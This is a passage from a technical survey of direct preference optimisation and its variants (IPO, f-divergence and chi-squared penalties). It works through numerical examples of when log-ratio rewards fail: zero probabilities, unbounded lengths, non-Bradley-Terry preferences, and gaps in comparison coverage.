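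Oh and colleagues use this result to score agents without training a reward model. They compare a released model with an earlier version of itself, which serves as the reference policy, and pick whichever of eight attempts has the best log-ratios. Across four benchmarks, this raised the average success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 54.7% for a typical attempt to 62.1%. The best of the trained reward models they tested reached 54.9%. The gains varied across benchmarks, and on two of them the method did no better than a single attempt in which the model always wrote its most probable token.

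They also trained a small model on two puzzle games for which they knew the exact reference policy. In Sokoban, where moves always go as intended, choosing among 128 attempts by log-ratio gave a successful one for each of 64 starting positions. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, this method did better than choosing at random but fell far short of the best available attempt. The theory predicts this kind of gap, because log-ratios measure the quality of decisions, while success in FrozenLake also depends on luck.

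## Zero probabilities, infinite rewards and penalties other than KL

The link between rewards and log-ratios can fail even in a deterministic environment. It requires positive reference probabilities, finite rewards and a finite normaliser, and it involves a logarithm because the penalty is KL divergence.

### Responses with zero probability

A language model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero. Truncated sampling then sets some of these probabilities to zero. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 to generate test responses. At each step, this method keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.95 and gives all the others zero probability. A response with even one excluded token therefore has zero probability.

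Suppose a truncated reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 100. With beta at 1, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward) and rescales, which gives (0.356, 0.644, 0). C's probability stays at zero because zero times exp(100) is zero, and the result would be the same if C's reward were −100. Any policy that gave C a positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) sets the DPO objective to minus infinity for such policies. C's log-ratio reward is β log(0/0), which is undefined, so nothing about C's reward can be recovered from the best policy.

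A tiny reference probability has a very different effect from a zero one. If beta were 0.1, C had a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ and every other response had a reward of 0, a reward of 4.6 would raise C's probability to about one half.

DPO training can avoid the problem by computing probabilities from the full softmax, even if a truncated sampler produced the responses. But if developers then use truncated sampling with the trained model, users receive responses from a different policy than the one the theorem describes. The sampler may exclude a response whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, even though its log-ratio reward is high.

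A developer may want to rule out a response completely, for instance because it is dangerous. No finite reward achieves this when the reference probability is positive. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and beta at 1, lowering C's reward from 0 to −10 still leaves C a probability of about 1 in 400,000. Ruling C out completely requires a reward of minus infinity. The formula still works in this case, since exp(−∞) is 0, and the best policy becomes (0.380, 0.620, 0). If two responses are ruled out, however, the difference between their rewards is undefined. Neither the rewards nor the policy can then represent the fact that people might find one worse than the other.

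### Responses of unlimited length

The earlier example of an infinite normaliser used an artificial list of numbered responses, but the normaliser can also be infinite for ordinary text if nothing limits its length.

Suppose the reference policy stops with probability 0.01 after each token, so that its responses average 100 tokens, and the reward is c per token. The probability of a response of n tokens is 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, and the normaliser is

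Z = Σ 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ × exp(cn / β), with the sum running over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Each term is 0.99 × exp(c / β) times the one before. The sum is finite only if this factor is below 1, so c must be less than −β log 0.99, or about 0.01005β. Below that threshold, the best policy stops after each token with probability 1 − 0.99 × exp(c / β). When β is 1, its responses average about 199 tokens if c is 0.005 and about 19,900 if c is 0.01. At or above the threshold, there is no best policy, because lengthening responses always adds more reward than KL penalty.

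With beta at 0.1, the threshold is about one point of reward per 1,000 tokens. A reward of 0.002 per token exceeds this threshold, even though it predicts that people would choose a 500-token response over a 400-token one only 55% of the time. An explicit reward model could represent this reward, while no log-ratio reward is equivalent to it. This advantage is of little use for training, because the second stage of RLHF would have no solution with such a reward.

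Capping response length ensures that a best policy exists, because it leaves finitely many responses, though that policy may not be sensible. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, a reward of 0.002 per token and beta at 0.1, half of the best policy's responses reach the cap, compared with about 1 in 23,000 from the reference policy.

### When one response always wins

Rewards can also become infinite because of the data. If people always prefer y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model can match that preference only in the limit of an infinite reward gap, so the best policy gives y′ zero probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that this happens at every beta. Doubling beta halves the change that a finite gap produces in the log-probabilities, but an infinite gap divided by a larger beta is still infinite, so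 the KL penalty has no effect.

People's preferences may rarely be certain, but they can look certain in a small dataset. If people prefer y 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour y about half the time. A single comparison always gives one response an observed win rate of 100%. The DPO loss for that comparison has no minimum, because widening the gap between the two responses' log-ratio rewards always lowers it further. Training therefore pushes a response that loses its only comparison towards zero probability. Azar and colleagues consider this case much more common in real data than a response that beats all others.

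The same argument applies to an explicit reward model, whose loss also keeps falling as the gap widens. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever a best-fitting finite reward exists, even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. They argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which stops it from fitting the data perfectly. Beta then matters again. If the reward model's gap stops at 3, the second stage changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of 20 at a beta of 1, but by only 1.35 at a beta of 10.

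DPO would give the same odds if its training stopped when the log-ratio gap reached 3. The weakness therefore lies in how far training widens the gap, not in the log-ratio form. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit this, but the length of training then partly determines how close the policy stays to the reference model, which beta was supposed to control.

### A bounded reward

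To fix this in the objective itself, Azar and colleagues write a general objective in terms of preference probabilities:

E[Ψ(P(y over y′ | x))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy, the comparison response y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds, log[q / (1 − q)], then the first term is the expected reward minus a constant, and the best policy is the one RLHF and DPO aim for. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% increases them about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%.

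Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets Ψ(q) = q. The reward of a response is then its average win rate against responses from μ, which lies between 0 and 1. The best policy has the familiar form, with this win rate as the reward:

β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = win rate of y − an offset for the prompt.

IPO therefore keeps the log-ratio but uses it to represent win rates instead. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so the best policy cannot change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1.

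The IPO loss on one comparison is

(log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2β))².

The target of 1/(2β) comes from counting each comparison in both orders. The target gap is 1/β when the winner is listed first and 0 when the loser is. Averaging the two squared errors gives the loss above, up to a constant. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises again once the gap exceeds 1/(2β).

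Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and people always choose the first. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win, their win rates against the reference policy are 0.75 and 0.25. The best IPO policy gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 51% at a beta of 10, 62% at 1 and 99.3% at 0.1. DPO pushes that probability toward 100% at all three betas. Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three responses, using one comparison of each pair. The first response beat the other two, and the second beat the third. DPO converged on the first response at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when beta was large. They left tests on language models to later work.

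The bounded reward has a drawback. If the first of the two responses wins only 80% of the time, IPO at a beta of 1 gives it a probability of 57%, and DPO gives it 80%. IPO's log-ratio gap is 0.3, and reading that as a Bradley-Terry reward would understate people's preference. IPO doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, and one should interpret its log-ratios as win rates.

### Responses to IPO

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds on IPO for safety training, explaining that an unbounded implicit reward can dominate the KL term, while bounded preferences cannot. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) confirms that the IPO loss and the penalised win-rate objective have the same solutions, provided that the search is restricted to policies with the right support. Azar and colleagues need a similar condition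 to prove that the solution is unique, namely that the responses available for comparison are exactly those with positive reference probability.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both could fall to a hundredth of their reference values without changing the loss. The same weakness underlies likelihood displacement in DPO, and bounding the reward does not fix it.

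Another objection concerns pairs that the reference model gets badly wrong. IPO's target for every recorded comparison is the same shift of 1/(2β) in the log-odds of the winning response over the losing one, however likely the reference model was to produce the losing response. At a beta of 0.1, this shift multiplies the odds by about 148. If the reference model gives the losing response 1,000 times the probability of the winning one, a policy with zero loss still gives it almost 7 times the probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general version of this result. This affects the text that the model generates, but the log-ratio reward still ranks the pair correctly, because it measures the change from the reference policy.

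Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, criticise DPO, IPO and the variants with other penalties as a group. Suppose people choose the first of two responses 73% of the time, and the reference policy already produces it 73% of the time. One might want to leave this policy alone. With beta at 1, DPO raises the policy's figure to 88% and IPO raises it to 77%. Hu and colleagues prove, under assumptions they call relatively mild, that any loss in this family that improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor also moves it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was already ideal.

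Whether 88% is a defect depends on the goal. Someone who wants the policy to reproduce the spread of human choices should object to it, but a reward maximiser is supposed to favour the better response more strongly than the reference policy does. The same disagreement arises over small values of beta, which make a KL-penalised policy concentrate on the single best response. Hu and colleagues propose losses that have no implicit reward, and report higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data. They object to the RLHF objective itself, which DPO inherits when it represents the reward perfectly.

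### Replacing the KL divergence

The logarithm in the log-ratio reward comes from the KL penalty, and other penalties lead to other formulas. Wang and colleagues consider the family of f-divergences,

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y | x) f(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

The function f is convex, and f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty.

To find the best policy, consider adding a little probability to response y. This changes the objective at a rate of r(x, y) − β f′(u(y)), where f′ is the derivative of f. If two responses both have positive probability, their rates must be equal, since otherwise moving probability from one to the other would improve the policy. Writing λ(x) for the common rate gives

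r(x, y) = β f′(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ(x).

The offset λ(x) is the same for every response, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss is the DPO loss with f′ in place of the logarithm. Wang and colleagues note that a more obvious derivation leaves the normaliser inside f′, where it cancels only for the KL penalty.

The formula applies only to responses with positive probability. For a response with zero probability, the rate can be lower than λ(x), because there is no probability left to take away. Its reward can then fall by any amount without affecting the policy.

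Generality therefore depends on whether the best policy ever gives a response zero probability. It never does if f′(u) tends to minus infinity as u tends to zero, because the marginal benefit of restoring probability then grows without bound. Wang and colleagues state their theorem for a reference policy with full support and an invertible f′ whose domain excludes zero. For the penalties they list, this amounts to the same condition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) omits this condition and presents the method as working for any f-divergence.

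The last column of the table assumes finitely many responses, finite rewards and full support.

| Penalty | f′(u) | Limit as u → 0 | Represents every class of rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in DPO | log u + 1 | −∞ | Yes |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −1/u | −∞ | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | log [2u / (1 + u)] | −∞ | Yes |
| Half chi-squared | u − 1 | −1 | No |
| Total variation | −½ below u = 1, ½ above | −½ | No |
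| KL plus half chi-squared | log u + u | −∞ | Yes |

Penalties that pass the test can still give very different results in training. Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. Accuracy was 67.2% with the usual KL penalty, 66.8% with Jensen-Shannon and 54.3% with forward KL. Response diversity rose in the same order.

One possible reason is that the implicit reward under forward KL, −β/u, starts at −β and can never exceed zero. With beta at 0.1, training can raise a preferred response's reward by at most 0.1, however probable the response becomes. Predicting a 95% preference takes a reward gap of about 3, so nearly all of the gap must come from cutting the rejected response's probability to about a thirtieth of its reference value or less. The theorem guarantees that some policy fits the preferences, but not that training can find it easily.

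### A penalty that allows zeros

Half the chi-squared divergence has f(u) = ½(u − 1)², so f′(u) = u − 1. One example has three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 5, a uniform reference policy and a beta of 1. If the policy always gives the third response, that response's ratio u is 3, so its rate is 5 − 2 = 3. The other two have zero probability, so their rates are 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. Neither exceeds 3, so the best policy is (0, 0, 1).

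If the rewards change to −10, 2 and 5, the first two rates become −9 and 3, which still don't exceed 3, and the best policy is again (0, 0, 1). The two sets of rewards are not equivalent. With the original rewards, people prefer the second response to the first 73% of the time, and with the new ones they almost always do. The policy gives these two responses the same ratio, so it predicts an even split between them.

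To represent rewards of 0, 1 and 5, a policy would need ratios for the last two responses that differ by 4. With a uniform reference policy over three responses, every ratio lies between 0 and 3, so no policy represents this class of rewards, and Theorem 1 has no counterpart for this penalty.

Fitting the loss to preferences then gives the wrong policy as well as the wrong rewards. If people compare all three pairs equally often and choose according to rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the policy that minimizes the loss is roughly (0, 0.08, 0.92). Giving the second response some probability lets the policy reflect part of people's preference for it over the first. A two-stage method with an explicit reward model could learn the true rewards and then find the correct policy, (0, 0, 1). Here, unlike in DPO, skipping the reward model changes the resulting policy even with unlimited data.

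The failure can occur with small rewards. If responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the best policy under this penalty is (0.4375, 0.5625, 0). Changing C's reward to any other value up to 0.125 leaves this policy the same.

### Mixing in a KL term

Huang and colleagues want a chi-squared penalty despite this failure because it is much better at discouraging a policy from relying on reward estimates that the data barely support. If a response has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, the data probably contain little information about it, and its estimated reward may be far too high. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of only 6.9 from the reference, but half its chi-squared divergence is 499.5.

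Adding the two penalties solves the problem at zero. The derivatives add up too, so the implicit reward becomes

β {log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)}.

When the ratio is near zero, the logarithm dominates and tends to minus infinity, so every response keeps some probability. When the ratio is large, the second term dominates and provides the stronger penalty. The table shows how this affects the two sets of rewards.

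| Penalty, with β = 1 | Best policy for rewards 0, 1, 5 | Best policy for rewards −10, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.007, 0.018, 0.976 | 0.0000003, 0.047, 0.953 |
| Half chi-squared | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| KL plus half chi-squared | 0.055, 0.123, 0.822 | 0.000003, 0.215, 0.785 |

With the mixed penalty, the two policies differ, and from each one we can recover all the differences between the rewards that produced it. The first response's probability in the last column is tiny, but it is enough to recover a reward of −10.

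The change to DPO takes one line of code. Huang and colleagues call the result χPO and prove that the amount of data it needs depends on how well the reference policy covers the policy one hopes to match. They measure coverage by the average of π/π_ref over that policy's own responses. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy among all the policies DPO searches over. The χPO proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and they show that no method can achieve the same guarantee for preferences in general.

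### Deriving the log-ratio without starting from KL

If other penalties give equally general rewards, generality does not distinguish the logarithm from the alternatives. Two papers from 2025 derive the logarithm from different starting points.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, combine a theory of human choice with a theory of loss functions. They require that a trained policy be the best starting point for a further round of training. This leads them to proper losses, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. The penalty must then be a Bregman divergence, a family that includes both KL divergence and squared distance. The reward difference between two responses becomes

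[G_y(π) − G_y(π_ref)] − [G_y′(π) − G_y′(π_ref)],

where G is the gradient of the convex function that defines the divergence. For the logarithmic loss, G_y(π) is log π(y | x) plus a constant, and the formula gives the log-ratio with beta at 1.

On the human side, they derive preference probabilities of the form F(u(x, y) − u(x, y′)), where u is now a utility and F is strictly increasing. The two probabilities for a pair may add up to less than 1, because people may decline to choose. The derivation places three conditions on people's choices:

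- The choices must extend to lotteries, which show one response with probability α and another with probability 1 − α.
- People who abstain on some pairs must do so consistently. For example, if they can choose between a zoo and a library, and between a maze and a library, and prefer the zoo and the maze, they must also be able to choose between the zoo and the maze.
- Strengths of preference must combine in order. If A beats B at least as often as D beats E, and B beats C at least as often as E beats F, then A must beat C at least as often as D beats F.

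These conditions are weaker than the Bradley-Terry model, but like that model they exclude cycles of majority preference.

In this account, the log-ratio is one option among many. Zhou and colleagues show that any valid choice of reward formula and loss can be combined with any of their models of human choice. But the support condition remains, because their formula contains an extra term for each response with zero probability, which vanishes when the policy has full support. For example, if the penalty is half the squared distance from a uniform reference policy and the rewards are 0, 1 and 5, the best policy is again (0, 0, 1). The first two rewards could take any values up to 4 without changing this policy, so the policy doesn't determine them.

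Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, make a stronger claim for the logarithm under narrower conditions. They treat training as an update from the reference policy π_ref to a target policy π*, and represent the information in that update as the ratio π*/π_ref, normalized to sum to one. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward β log(π*/π_ref), then β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant is the only form of reward that lets preference training recover π*.

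That result is close to its premise, since it assumes that the preferences already depend on log-ratios. The more informative part concerns the data that would produce such preferences. Suppose the preferred responses come from the reference policy and the rejected ones come from another policy, π_l. For two responses a and b, the log-odds that a is the preferred one are then

log [π_ref(a) / π_l(a)] − log [π_ref(b) / π_l(b)].

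These log-odds match the DPO formula if π_ref/π_l is proportional to (π*/π_ref)^β. The step from π_l to the reference policy π_ref must therefore point in the same direction as the step from π_ref to the target π*.

In the example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a target of (0.360, 0.587, 0.053), the rejected responses would have to come from a policy of about (0.433, 0.096, 0.471). This is the best policy for the opposite rewards, −1, −2 and 0. Real datasets are unlikely to match this pattern exactly. The derivation also requires full support for all three policies and enough data to cover every response.

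Won and colleagues tested the claim on synthetic data built to meet the condition, and DPO came closer to the target policy than four other methods did. They also found that the ratio π*/π_ref, which favours the log-ratio reward, explained preferences in real instruction-following data better than the target policy itself, which would favour β log π as the reward.

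## What comparisons can and cannot determine about a reward

DPO can fail to learn the right reward even with a KL penalty, full support and a policy that can be any distribution. People's preferences may not match any reward function under the Bradley-Terry model, or the data may lack the comparisons needed to tell one reward from another. Training an explicit reward model has both problems too, although missing comparisons can lead the two methods to different policies.

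### Preferences that match no reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences between rewards, so around any three responses they sum to zero:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

A cycle of preferences breaks this rule because all three log-odds are positive, but preferences with a consistent order can break it too. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7. The log-odds of each win are 0.847, so the sum is 0.847 + 0.847 − 0.847 = 0.847. For the sum to be zero, A would have to beat C with probability 0.845.

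Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Suppose the reward of every response is its log-odds of beating C, which can be any one of the responses. If the sum around A, B and C is zero, the log-odds of A beating B are r(A) − r(B), as the model requires. The same step works for every other pair. For ten responses, the 45 preference probabilities and 9 free scores counted earlier leave 36 conditions, one for each independent triangle.

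If a dataset has only one pair of responses per prompt, it never compares three responses with each other. Every set of win rates strictly between 0 and 1 then fits some reward, so a good fit to such data is no evidence that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### What a mismatch costs

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model with a quantity they call triangle-curl. They draw three responses at random, add up the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, then square the sum and average over many draws. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

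They then bound the excess loss, which is the gap between the lowest DPO loss that any set of scores can achieve and the lowest loss possible if each pair could have its own prediction. With unrestricted scores, the excess is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, because score differences can approximate the log-odds with an average squared error as low as one third of the triangle-curl, and the logistic loss rises by at most one eighth of the squared error.

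The lower bound is δ²/6 times the triangle-curl and applies when all true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. The table gives both bounds for three equally common responses, with δ = 0.2. As in the theorem, the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently, so a third of the pairs compare a response with itself and add no excess loss.

| Preferences, each with probability 0.7 | Sum around the triangle | Triangle-curl | Lower bound | Actual excess loss | Upper bound |
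|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, A beats C | 0.847 | 0.160 | 0.0011 | 0.0056 | 0.0066 |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 2.542 | 1.436 | 0.0096 | 0.055 | 0.060 |

With the consistent order, the errors are small. The best scores predict win rates of 64%, 64% and 76%, where the true rate is always 70%, and they still rank every pair correctly. With the cycle, the best scores are all equal, so every prediction is 50%. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang et al.) similarly finds that any Bradley-Terry reward model performs like a random guess on cyclic preferences.

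Wills and colleagues prove that a large enough network can bring its scores as close as desired to the best possible scores, but that enlarging the network does not remove the part of the excess loss due to triangle-curl. For the lower bound, they clip the scores to a fixed range and assume that no preference is close to certain.

An explicit reward model has the same limit because it also gives each response a single score. Zhang and colleagues' model does not have this limit and can represent cyclic preferences. It beat a Bradley-Terry model by up to 9.1% on RewardBench, a test of reward models.

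Without a reward function, the best policy is less clear. In the same cycle, if the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and people compare all pairs equally often, DPO leaves the policy unchanged. But C beats that policy's responses 54% of the time, because half of them are A, which usually loses to C. Moving some probability to C would therefore produce a policy that beats the original more than half the time.

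*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) describes a version of IPO that keeps collecting comparisons between responses from the current policy. The method aims for an equilibrium at which no other policy would do better against the current one, after KL penalties. As in ordinary IPO, the log-ratio reward represents win rates, but here they are measured against the policy's own responses, so they change with the policy instead of forming a fixed reward.

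### What fitting recovers when no reward fits

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a reward to comparisons finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. When no reward fits perfectly, the fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

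How often each pair appears in the data can change which response scores highest. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons more often than not. But if all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores rank B first and predict that people prefer B to A 59% of the time, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. If A and B are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the scores rank A first and predict that people prefer A to B 53% of the time. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and the two rankings would still differ if more data were collected in the same proportions.

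In an experiment with synthetic preferences, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no reward fitted them exactly, but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. As the number of training comparisons grew to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original probabilities, but from 10.2 to only 6.6 with the altered ones. The learned scores approached the best-fitting reward about equally well in both cases.

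They also prove that data always fit the model if the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋, as in the setup of Won and colleagues. The reward is then log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]. For example, if a strong model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a weak one gives them 0.3 and 0.7, then A wins 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12) = 78% of the comparisons between A and B. The model gives the same figure when the rewards are the log-ratios, 0.693 for A and −0.560 for B. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise describes DPO as adjusting the reference policy by the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one.

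Nobody has judged A or B in this example. The reward measures how much more often the strong model produces a response than the weak model does, so it is a good guide to quality only if the strong model is better in the ways that matter. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit therefore doesn't show that the reward reflects human preferences.

### When people disagree

Pooled choices from different people can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if each person follows it. For example, if half of the people have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent, the group prefers A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the group would then have to prefer A to C 83% of the time, but it does so only 74% of the time because the indifferent half always splits evenly.

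Larger disagreements can produce cycles. Suppose a third of people rank three responses ABC, a third rank them BCA and a third rank them CAB, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Wills and colleagues cite a result by Dong, Yu and Pourpart that separates the excess loss caused by such cycles from the loss caused by a model's limited ability to represent rewards.

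Triangle-curl does not detect every problem with pooling people's choices. Suppose A's reward is 3 higher than B's for 60% of people, and B's is 10 higher than A's for the other 40%. People then choose A 57% of the time, so the fitted reward is higher for A. But if rewards can be compared between people, the average reward is 2.2 higher for B. With only two responses there is no triangle to check, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled choices exactly. An explicit reward model trained on these choices would also score A higher.

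### Comparisons that leave gaps

Even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, comparisons determine the difference in reward between two responses only if they link the two, either directly or through other responses. For example, comparing A with B and B with C also determines the difference between A and C. Linked responses form a group, and adding a different constant to the rewards in each group doesn't change how well they fit the comparisons.

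Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each with a reference probability of 0.25, and beta is 1. People compare only response 1 with response 2, and response 3 with response 4. They prefer 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, each 75% of the time. Many policies minimise the DPO loss, because a policy only has to make response 1 three times as likely as response 2, and response 3 three times as likely as response 4.

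| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Predicted preference for 1 over 3 | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between the pairs | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 50% | 0.562 |
| Most on the first pair | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 90% | 0.562 |
| Most on the second pair | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 10% | 0.562 |

Every response appears in the data, yet the policies differ completely on whether response 1 is better than response 3. Comparing a response from one pair with a response from the other, often enough to estimate the win rate, would determine which is better. In the last row, responses 1 and 2 are both less likely than under the reference policy, although response 1 wins most of its comparisons.

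*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han et al., 2025) calls the DPO loss under-specified for this reason. A finite target for a pair's win rate gives only one equation for the probabilities of its two responses. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang et al., 2025) traces the same problem to the Bradley-Terry model, whose maximum likelihood estimate is not always unique. Only one of the policies that minimise the loss has log-ratio rewards that match the true rewards up to an offset. The paper proposes replacing Bradley-Terry with an energy-based preference model.

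Calandriello and colleagues show how to construct more solutions when some responses never appear in the data. If we take any solution, multiply the probabilities of the responses in the data by the same small number, and distribute the remaining probability among the other responses in any way, the loss stays at its minimum. They also prove that the solution is unique if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution that covers every response. Such draws ensure that every pair appears, whereas the four-response example is missing some pairs.

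### How probability reaches responses that nobody compared

The loss allows both responses in a pair to lose probability, but whether they do depends on training. If every response had its own logit, or raw score, each training step would raise the preferred response's logit and lower the rejected one's by the same amount.

Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 0.01, the rejected one has 0.90, and responses outside the data have the remaining 0.09. Raising the preferred response's logit by 1 and lowering the rejected one's by 1 changes these probabilities to 0.06, 0.74 and 0.20. The total probability of the other responses more than doubles, although their logits do not change. The rejected response loses 0.16, but the preferred one gains only 0.05 because it was so unlikely to begin with. If the preferred and rejected responses had started with equal probabilities, the others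 would have lost probability instead.

When DPO trains on one pair and each response has its own logit, the preferred response never becomes less likely. Both responses can become less likely only if their logits are tied to those of other responses, as they are in a neural network with shared parameters. For example, suppose a short, a medium and a long response have equal reference probabilities, and the model can adjust only how strongly it favours length. People compare only the short and medium responses and prefer the medium one 73% of the time. With beta at 1, DPO fits a reward that rises by 1 at each step in length. The probability of the short response falls from 0.333 to 0.090, and that of the medium response falls to 0.245 even though people preferred it. The probability of the long response, which nobody judged, rises to 0.665.

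Favouring long responses is good generalisation if people like them best but a serious error if people dislike them, and the data do not show which is true. Fitting an explicit reward model with the same single adjustable number would give the same rewards and policy.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran a larger version of this test in *The Importance of Online Data*. They simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and rewards that were linear in those features, then generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model made the preferred responses less likely on average and the best response more likely. Training can therefore succeed even when the preferred responses become less likely, as the earlier result about the average log-ratio also suggests.

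Song and colleagues then removed the shared features. They used 500 responses with unrelated random rewards and compared only the first 250. DPO raised the average probability of the other 250, even though the data contained no information about which of them were good.

### Coverage and the reference policy

RLHF applies its KL penalty to responses that the policy itself generates, so it penalizes a policy that moves to unusual responses. The DPO loss lacks this safeguard because it depends only on the responses in the dataset.

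Song and colleagues prove that this difference can be extreme. In a simple case, the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first two have equal rewards, and beta is 1, so the best policy is the reference policy. Another policy has log-ratio rewards of −0.1 instead of 0 for the first two responses. It gives each of them a probability of 0.452 and the third response the remaining 0.095. Its squared error on responses from the reference policy is only 0.01, and it correctly predicts a 50% preference between the first two, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

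For a real language model, the penalty would be finite. If the reference probability of the third response were 10⁻¹⁰, and the probabilities of the other two were adjusted slightly, the same policy would have a KL divergence of about 1.9. This is still a large penalty for an error that can't be detected from the preference data.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO performs well under a condition they call global coverage, which requires that no possible policy make any response more than C times as probable as it is under the reference policy. Their bound on the loss in performance grows in proportion to C. If some response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, C must be at least 10⁵⁰, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

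RLHF needs less coverage than DPO. If the explicit reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, because otherwise the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. Coverage therefore matters only for policies within that bound. In the previous example, with β = 1, an explicit reward model that overrated the third response by 5 would raise that response's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

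This advantage depends on beta. With beta at 0.1, the same error of 5 would give the third response nearly all the probability. The advantage also depends on limiting the scores, since an explicit model with unlimited scores could fail as badly as DPO. Song and colleagues consider limits realistic because developers often clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning, whereas nothing comparable limits the log-ratio.

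In practice, DPO often stays closer to the reference policy than the worst case allows. Asadi and colleagues trained the Zephyr-7B model on UltraFeedback with different values of beta and used 32 generated responses per prompt to estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy. Larger values of beta kept the model closer to that policy. They suggest that training puts little pressure on the model to move probability to responses very different from those in the data.

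### Adding what the data leave out

Several remedies add a rule for choosing among policies with the same DPO loss. C2-DPO limits how far the probabilities of a pair can move together. In its logarithmic version, it adds to the loss on each pair

λ (log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] + log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])²,

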